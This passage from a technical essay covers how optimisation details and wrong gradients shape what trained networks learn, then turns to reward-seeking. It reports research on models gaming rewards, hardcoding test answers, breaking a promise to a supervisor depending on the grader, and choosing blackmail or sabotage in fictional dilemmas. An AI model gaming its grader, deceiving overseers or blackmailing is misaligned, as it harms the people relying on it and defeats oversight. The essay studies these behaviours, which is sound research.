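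The exact exponent is ln(1 − ηa) = −ηa − (ηa)²/2 − (ηa)³/3 − …. The gradient flow keeps the first term and the modified loss keeps the first two, but the series does not converge when ηa > 1. In *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, Rosca (2023) derives a flow that is exact on quadratic losses, using complex numbers to represent the jumps.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every global minimum of the stated loss is also a global minimum of the modified loss. Finite steps can still change which minimum training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies two weights. The loss in the simplest case is ½(1 − ab)², so any a and b whose product is 1 fit perfectly. The modified loss multiplies this by 1 + ½η(a² + b²), which favours small weights.

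Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, gradient flow ends where a² + b² = 4.47. With gradient descent, the final sum is 4.32 at a learning rate of 0.2 and 3.65 at a rate of 0.4. At a perfect fit, a² + b² is also the largest curvature of the loss, so gradient descent reaches a flatter minimum at the higher rate. All three paths reach a loss of zero, so the stated loss alone doesn't determine where they end.

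### Minibatches, momentum and Adam

With minibatches, the stated loss and the modified loss can even have different minima. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) assume that training visits every minibatch once per epoch, and they average over the possible orders. The modified loss then penalises the average squared length of the minibatch gradients. This equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the average squared distance of the minibatch gradients from it, so training also avoids parameters where the minibatch gradients differ greatly.

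Suppose the loss is the average of ½(w − 1)² and 2(w + 1)², and each minibatch contains one of these two terms. The stated loss is lowest at w = −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the modified loss is lowest at −0.641, and SGD with random order settles at −0.652 on average. The modified loss accounts for most of the shift from −0.6. If the model could fit both examples exactly, both minibatch gradients would be zero at the same point and there would be no shift.

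The derivation requires that the learning rate times the number of minibatches per epoch be small. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, this product is 50. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme. Their experiments support the idea more than the exact formula, since adding the penalty to the loss at a low learning rate recovered the test accuracy of a higher rate.

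Other optimisers have different modified losses. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2024) quotes a formula for momentum in which the penalty grows by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β) at the same effective learning rate, where β is the share of the old average that each step keeps. For β = 0.9, that factor is 19.

Their own result concerns Adam, whose running average of squared gradients keeps a share ρ of its old value at each step. For most of full-batch training, the modified loss is approximately

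f + (η/2)[(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] ‖∇f‖₁,

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With the common settings β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The sign is negative, so Adam favours steep regions where plain gradient descent avoids them. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of network, a stronger predicted preference for steepness went with worse performance on new images.

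This may help explain why adaptive methods sometimes generalise worse. But changing ρ also changes how quickly Adam reacts to new gradients, so the experiments don't isolate the cause. And with η = 0.001, the coefficient of ‖∇f‖₁ is about −1, which is not a small correction.

### Training at the edge of stability

All these formulas assume small steps, but networks often train with larger ones. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) studies training with these larger steps. The sharpness, S, is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if S exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, S tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, but training does not diverge. Instead, it enters a regime called the edge of stability, in which the parameters oscillate, S hovers around 2/η, and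 the loss fluctuates but falls over the long run.

A loss with two parameters, f = ½y(x² − 1), shows the mechanism. The curvature in the x direction is y. With a learning rate η of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1y and adds 0.05(1 − x²) to y. While y is below 20, x shrinks and y climbs. Above 20, x changes sign at every step and grows, and once x² exceeds 1, y falls again. At the balance point, x alternates between 1 and −1 and y stays at 20, which is 2/η. Gradient flow does not oscillate, so x goes to 0 and y rises forever. The flow on the modified loss of Barrett and Dherin has the same error.

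In general, let the parameters oscillate around an average position w̄ by a distance z along the sharpest direction u. Then

∇f(w̄ + zu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + zSu + ½z²∇S.

Over many steps the middle term averages to zero because z does. The last term does not, because z² is never negative, so the oscillation pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. If σ² is the average of z², and we count time in steps, the average position follows

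dw/dt = −η(∇f + ½σ²∇S).

Cohen and colleagues call this the central flow. They find σ² by requiring S to stay at 2/η, which gives σ² = −2(∇S·∇f)/‖∇S‖². In the two-parameter example, σ² is 1, which matches x² at the balance point.

Substituting σ² turns the direction into the true gradient minus its component along ∇S. ⊥Grad deliberately makes the same kind of change by removing the component along the weights. Both remaining directions still lead downhill, so the stated loss never rises along the central flow, though it falls more slowly than along the gradient flow. On average, training therefore minimises the stated loss within the region where S is at most 2/η. Doubling the learning rate halves the permitted sharpness and speeds up training within that region.

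To test this, Cohen and colleagues trained six kinds of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and an LSTM, and computed the central flow alongside. The central flow generally stayed close to the real parameters, while the gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. On a convolutional network, adding the gradient penalty (η/4)‖∇f‖² slightly improved the gradient flow before the edge of stability, where it was already accurate. After that point, neither version of the gradient flow tracked the real path, but the central flow did.

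The comparison also casts doubt on some evidence for the gradient penalty. Barrett and Dherin found that adding an explicit penalty improved a ResNet's test accuracy, and took this as support for their account. But an explicit penalty also lowers the sharpness at which training starts to oscillate. When Cohen and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and added the penalty that corresponds to a rate of 0.04, this threshold dropped from 200 to 78. Accuracy may therefore have improved because the oscillation forced training toward flatter solutions.

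The central flow is derived by informal averaging and has no proof. The experiments used full-batch training without momentum, on small networks and at most 1,000 training examples, because simulating the flow takes a lot of computation. The flow is less accurate at very high learning rates, with ReLUs, and often with the cross-entropy loss. Minibatch training also reduces curvature, apparently more strongly than full-batch training does, but nobody has yet derived a central flow for it.

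Cohen and colleagues also analyse RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. In a simplified version with one step size for all parameters, the oscillation adjusts the step to 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever learning rate the user sets. The learning rate only controls how strongly training avoids sharp regions. These methods usually reach the edge of stability early, so the bias toward steep regions that Cattaneo and colleagues derived for Adam with small steps may apply to only a short part of a typical run.

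### When a wrong gradient belongs to another loss

With a single parameter, every update rule is the gradient of some function, which we can find by integrating the rule. In the earlier one-weight example of the straight-through estimator (STE), the rounded weight has a target of 0.4. The update uses −0.4 as its gradient when w is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.6 when w is between 0.5 and 1.5. Integrating this gives a V-shaped function with its minimum at w = 0.5, the rounding boundary, which is why the latent weight kept oscillating around 0.5 and never settled on the best integer.

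For a single threshold unit with a fixed output weight, the STE also follows the gradient of a loss other than the stated one, however many inputs the unit receives. If the stated loss is the squared error, the target output is 1 and the surrogate is the identity, the STE follows the gradient of the perceptron loss, max(0, −u), where u is the unit's total input. Similarly, clipping each example's gradient in linear regression minimises a Huber loss.

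For many quantised weights, the best available account comes from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PARQ*. They add a penalty λΨ to the loss, where λ sets its strength, and update two sets of weights:

1. The latent weights u accumulate gradients: u becomes u − η∇f(w).
2. The working weights w are the values that minimise γλΨ(w) + ½‖w − u‖², where γ is the sum of all learning rates so far.

If Ψ is zero on the grid and infinite everywhere else, the second step rounds u to the nearest grid value, and the procedure is exactly the STE. The problem is then to minimise f over grid values only, which is what the trainer wants but is very hard to solve. Jin and colleagues instead use a convex penalty made of straight segments that meet at the grid values. The second step then rounds softly at first and approaches ordinary rounding as γ grows, so the STE is the limiting form of a method with the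 objective f + λΨ. If f is convex, the penalised loss of the latest weights provably approaches its minimum.

In the one-weight example, let the grid be −1, 0 and 1, with Ψ(w) = |w| inside this range and λ = 0.5. The penalised loss ½(w − 0.4)² + 0.5|w| is lowest at 0, the best grid value. While w is 0, the latent weight rises by 0.4 for each unit of γ, but the boundary it must cross to change w rises by 0.5, so the latent weight never reaches it. With the STE, the boundary stays at 0.5 and the latent weight keeps crossing it. But the penalty can also give a poor answer. If the target is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the best grid value is 1, but the penalised minimum is at 0.1, or at 0 if λ is 0.6 or more.

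Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem does not cover them. The practical version of PARQ also estimates the grid during training and follows a preset schedule from no rounding to full rounding. The table shows its mean test accuracy in percent over three seeds.

| Network and data | Bits per weight | STE | PARQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 89.56 | 90.48 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 91.55 | 91.34 |
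| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 66.17 | 66.71 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 1 | 70.07 | 71.06 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 4 | 79.57 | 79.61 |

PARQ gains up to one point at one bit per weight and almost nothing at four. A method with a proper objective therefore helps only a little here, perhaps because both methods end up rounding in the same way. *Quantization through Piecewise-Affine Regularization* (2025) derives conditions under which penalties of this kind put the weights on the grid. Li and colleagues object that such accounts do not explain why STE training can beat the same amount of full-precision training followed by rounding.

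### When no loss exists

A second trainable layer is enough to rule out any loss. Let a network compute v·H(w), where H is 0 for negative w and 1 for positive w, and let the loss be ½(v·H(w) − 1)². If s(w) is the surrogate slope of the step, the surrogate gradient has the components

- for v: (vH − 1)H
- for w: (vH − 1)v s.

If these two components formed the gradient of a loss, the v component would change with w at the same rate as the w component changes with v. Away from the step, H is constant, so the v component does not change with w. The w component changes with v at the rate (2vH − 1)s, which is −s for negative w and (2v − 1)s for positive w. Where s is positive, the two rates therefore differ except at v = ½ with positive w, so no loss has this gradient. This agrees with the numerical loop test by Gygax and Zenke, which used a slightly larger network.

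Some designers deliberately give up the loss. *Beyond scalar losses* (2026) trains networks that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. It takes the derivative of a standard overlap score and rescales each pixel's share so that it stays large when the network is confidently wrong. In an appendix, the paper compares the cross-derivatives, as above, and concludes that the rescaled derivative is not the gradient of any loss.

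An arbitrary derivative at an isolated kink is much less serious. For example, software has to choose some value for the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) develops a calculus for functions with kinks. In this calculus, a generalised gradient may differ from the true one only on a set of zero volume, so it does not cover a surrogate that changes the slope over a whole interval.

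### Predicting training without a loss

A modified loss lets us say what training minimises. It gives every parameter setting a value, and small training steps can only lower that value, so training can't cycle. Without a loss, we can still find the points where the updates are zero, test whether training returns to them after a small disturbance, and calculate the average drift.

For example, suppose the network v·H(w) starts with w negative and is trained with s = 1 everywhere and very small steps. While w is negative, v doesn't move. If v is positive, w rises until it crosses the step, after which v moves to 1 and the loss reaches zero. If v is negative, w falls forever and the loss stays at ½.

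If w starts positive and v negative, v rises towards 1, but w falls until v becomes positive. Dividing w's rate of change by v's gives dw/dv = v, so w − ½v² stays constant. Training therefore succeeds only if w starts above ½v². From v = −1, it succeeds if w = 0.6 and fails if w = 0.4. The true gradient would succeed from both points because it never moves w, but it would fail from every negative w. Switching from the true gradient to the surrogate therefore makes training succeed from some starting points and fail from others, and we can tell which without having a loss.

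Average drift can be informative even when training never settles. In the one-weight example, it was enough to determine the rounded weight's long-run average, 0.4.

Backward error analysis also works without a loss, since the correction F₁ = −½JF applies to any smooth update direction F. For example, the flow F(x, y) = (−y, x) circles the origin at a constant distance. The correction is (x/2, y/2), which points outward, so finite steps spiral away from the origin. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step. Rosca applies this kind of analysis to games in which two networks train against each other, each with its own loss. In reinforcement learning, the average semi-gradient update can also be zero at the correct values, but whether training reaches them depends on whether that point is stable.

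## Can the loss still predict what a trained model will do?

Even when we know which function training minimises, we may not know how the trained model will behave on new inputs. Predictions from the loss usually rest on one of three claims:

- Training lowers the stated loss.
- The stated loss determines which solution training finds.
- The trained model pursues low loss, or high reward, as a goal.

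Most wrong gradients still lower the stated loss, although semi-gradients can diverge and straight-through updates may never converge. They are mainly evidence against the claim that the loss determines the solution, because changing only the backward pass can lead training to a different solution. They are weak evidence about a model's goals, since a network can reach a low loss without representing the loss.

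### Solutions with the same loss

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a well-known game-playing agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviors earn the same reward in training and differ only when the coin is somewhere else.

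A model with two weights, a and b, shows how training leads to one such habit over another. It scores a place as ax + by, where x is 1 if the coin is there and y is 1 if the place is the right-hand end. In training, x and y are both always 1 and the target score is 1, so the loss is ½(a + b − 1)². Any a and b that add up to 1 give zero loss.

| Starting a, b | Update | Final a, b | Score of the coin elsewhere | Score of the right end without the coin |
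|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | True gradient | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | True gradient with b's derivative dropped | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.6 | True gradient | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The final loss is zero in every row. If the agent heads for the place with the higher score, it goes to the coin when we drop b's derivative and to the right end when we start from b = 0.6. We can't predict which will happen from the loss alone, but we can from the starting weights and the update rule, because the true gradient always changes a and b by the same amount.

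Larger networks show the same problem. In the arithmetic experiment on truncation, networks that did almost equally well within the training range differed enormously on problems with larger results.

Random feedback failed on ImageNet until learning brought it close to the true gradient, so the loss still matters. It is a good guide to what a trained model will do when the candidate solutions differ widely in loss, but a poor one when their losses are nearly equal.

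### What a reward does to a network

Whether a trained model pursues reward is a separate dispute, mostly about reinforcement learning. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes the network to make certain actions more likely in certain situations, and is not by definition the agent's goal. The argument is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, though Turner draws a similar lesson for losses.

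Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the update mostly strengthens computations about those. If the robot later works out that the button triggers its updates, it still has no trained tendency to press the button. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers the reward to the finished task when it can have only one, and he doubts that training will usually produce such an agent.

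Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for earning reward, in reply to the obvious objection that it selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans don't care about that above all else.

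The original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. A gradient depends on which changes to the weights would make an action more likely, not on which weights produced the action. In the model wx, for example, the weight w contributes nothing to the output when it is zero, but its gradient is usually not zero.

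This correction makes wrong gradients relevant to Turner's account. Two copies of a network can take the same action and receive the same reward, yet change differently if one uses a surrogate derivative or a shorter backward pass. We therefore need to know the backward rule as well as the reward to predict which computations the reward will strengthen.

### The argument from lower loss

In reply to Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that if one solution has a lower loss than another, there is strong reason to expect training to find the lower-loss one. Real rewards never match the intended task perfectly. An agent that understands the world well can therefore get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and gradient descent should favour the first strategy over time.

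Christiano also doubted that training would miss the strategy merely because the agent doesn't start with it. Language models learned to use the meanings of words, although they didn't do so when training began. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, gave the example of training on human ratings, where thinking about reward almost always helps an agent slightly because it can work out which action the rater will score highest.

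Turner answered that an agent learns only from what it tries. Suppose it has always earned a reward of 1 for finding raspberries, and a maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, no update will teach it to look for blueberries. It might stay out deliberately because it foresees that the reward would change what it wants. A commenter, jacob_cannell, objected that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the larger reward and would get it.

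A short calculation shows what each side gets right. Suppose a model uses an alternative strategy with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the sigmoid, and the alternative earns Δ more reward than the usual strategy. The true gradient of the average reward with respect to θ is

Δp(1 − p).

This is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so training favours the better strategy, as Christiano expects. But if p starts small, raising it to ½ takes about 1/(ηΔp) steps. With η and Δ both equal to 0.1, it takes roughly 10,000 steps from a starting probability of 1%, and 100 million from one in a million. At p = 0, as in the maze example, the gradient is zero however large the prize is.

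Even with the exact gradient, the outcome of a training run of realistic length depends on what the model does at the start. The calculation doesn't account for weight sharing between strategies in real networks, where training on one strategy can make another more or less likely.

The starting probability also explains why Turner has since withdrawn one argument. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before the agent has learned what reward is. But language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may sometimes reason about rewards from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

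### Different motives, same reward

Recent versions of the argument from selection no longer single out reward as the goal. A trained model might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a patchwork of context-dependent habits, or have some almost arbitrary long-term aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that these rival predictions share a justification, which is that any such model would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

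Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). Reward-seeking is a natural prediction because the goal is simple and leads to high reward without unnecessary intermediate reasoning, and a range of goals close to it are plausible for the same two reasons.

According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. By the post's own account, the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. So the argument from lower loss narrows the candidates to those that earn a high reward, but we need something else to choose between them.

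### Does behaviour follow the grader?

Turner distinguishes two behaviours in reply to reports that language models "hack" their rewards, which may seem to refute the essay. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by hardcoding the answers that a program's tests expect. In reward optimisation, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates the reward. Turner argues that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, and stands by the essay's core claims.

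When a model writes "This will get a higher reward", it could be expressing a goal or using loose language for doing well, and its written reasoning is not enough to tell which. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

They used two ways of writing Python code that do the same job, list comprehensions and for-loops. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards list comprehensions while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers for-loops. A second copy read the reverse. The grader gap is

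(share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops).

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities and negative for one that follows the other authority. Opposing authorities matter because a model might otherwise write comprehensions just because it has read a lot about them, or because it predicts that the user likes them too.

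Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. The average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed less.

The same pattern appeared for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents had described either a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task. This difference strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour.

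The researchers checked the measure on models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their rewards. For one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Even a model without this extra training can therefore follow the grader to some extent. This makes the growth of the gap during training better evidence than its size at any one point.

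This finding supports Christiano's expectation that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend more on what the grader rewards, but it does not show that o3 came to value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other aim, whereas Turner's prediction is about models that choose reward over the task and try to influence the reward signal. Both could therefore be right. A model whose honesty depends on its grader is worrying under either definition.

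The experiment also doesn't show whether a wrong gradient contributed to the trend, because it compared checkpoints from one run and did not vary the update rule. A reward that favours pleasing the grader could produce the same trend under the exact gradient.

### Poor generalisation without a wrong gradient

Safety training often works on the cases it covers and fails elsewhere. The choice of training data can cause this failure even without biased updates.

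In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations. This is supervised training, whose usual loss has an informative exact gradient, so it needs no surrogate derivative or semi-gradient. They evaluated the model on three tests that present fictional dilemmas in which it can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model took the harmful option, averaged over the three tests.

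| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with refusals that discuss ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The refusals that reduced harmful choices only to 15% and those that reduced them to 3% showed the same decision but differed in how fully they explained it. Someone who knew only that the model had learned to refuse in such dilemmas would have failed to predict most of the difference in harmful choices.

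In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only comments, so this data was the least like the tests. It worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled the tests, and it also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on them, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies.

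Training can improve a model's behavior on tests that don't appear in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues cannot fully explain why documents work better than conversations with the same content.

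These experiments are a control for claims about gradient bias. The researchers changed the examples, which also changed the stated loss, and generalisation changed greatly. Even if the optimiser clipped some gradients, clipping alone is unlikely to explain the differences between datasets. When a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, we should first ask which situations the loss didn't cover.

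The starting model can matter just as much. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of intended behaviour before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described. This resembles the two-weight example, where the same loss and true gradient led to different habits from different starting weights.

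Such failures are still common. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The basic science of generalisation is now among the team's priorities.

But some methods do generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to design training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the agents could measure their progress because all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so these results are weaker evidence about failures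 that nobody has yet learned to measure.

### What a forecaster should record

A forecaster should start with the loss and the training data, including which features always occur together in the examples. Checking this would have shown that the coin was always at the right end. To predict which of several solutions with similar losses a model will learn, the forecaster also needs to know how it was trained.

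| Record | Include | Why it can change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | The optimiser, and every derivative that training replaces or drops | Semi-gradients and full gradients produced different policies from the same data and starting weights |
| Clipping | The threshold, what it applies to, and how often it acts | Clipping each example can reverse the average update and reduce the influence of rare groups |
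| Truncation | Which steps receive a gradient, not only how many | Two networks with gradients through six updates scored 71% and 9% on larger results |
| Initial model | Earlier training data, and how often the model already shows the behaviour in question | Random rewards raised one model family's mathematics scores but did little for others |
| Step size | The learning rate, its schedule and the batch size | Larger steps can lead to flatter solutions among those that fit equally well |

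The settings in a configuration file don't always show how much clipping affected a run. In the comparison of clipping rules on a 19-billion-parameter language model, global clipping almost never acted after the warm-up, while CAST was still altering most of the weight matrices near the end. A forecaster could reasonably ignore clipping only in the global clipping run.

The most useful thing to measure in the initial model is often how frequently it already shows the behaviour. If a language model reasons about its grader in 1% of responses before training, the calculation above suggests that a small extra reward could make this common within a long run. If it does so in one response in a million, the same reward would probably have no visible effect, unless training on something else first made the behaviour more frequent. The rate is therefore worth measuring again at several checkpoints,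 on cases unlike the training data, because the loss may be low even if the rate has changed.
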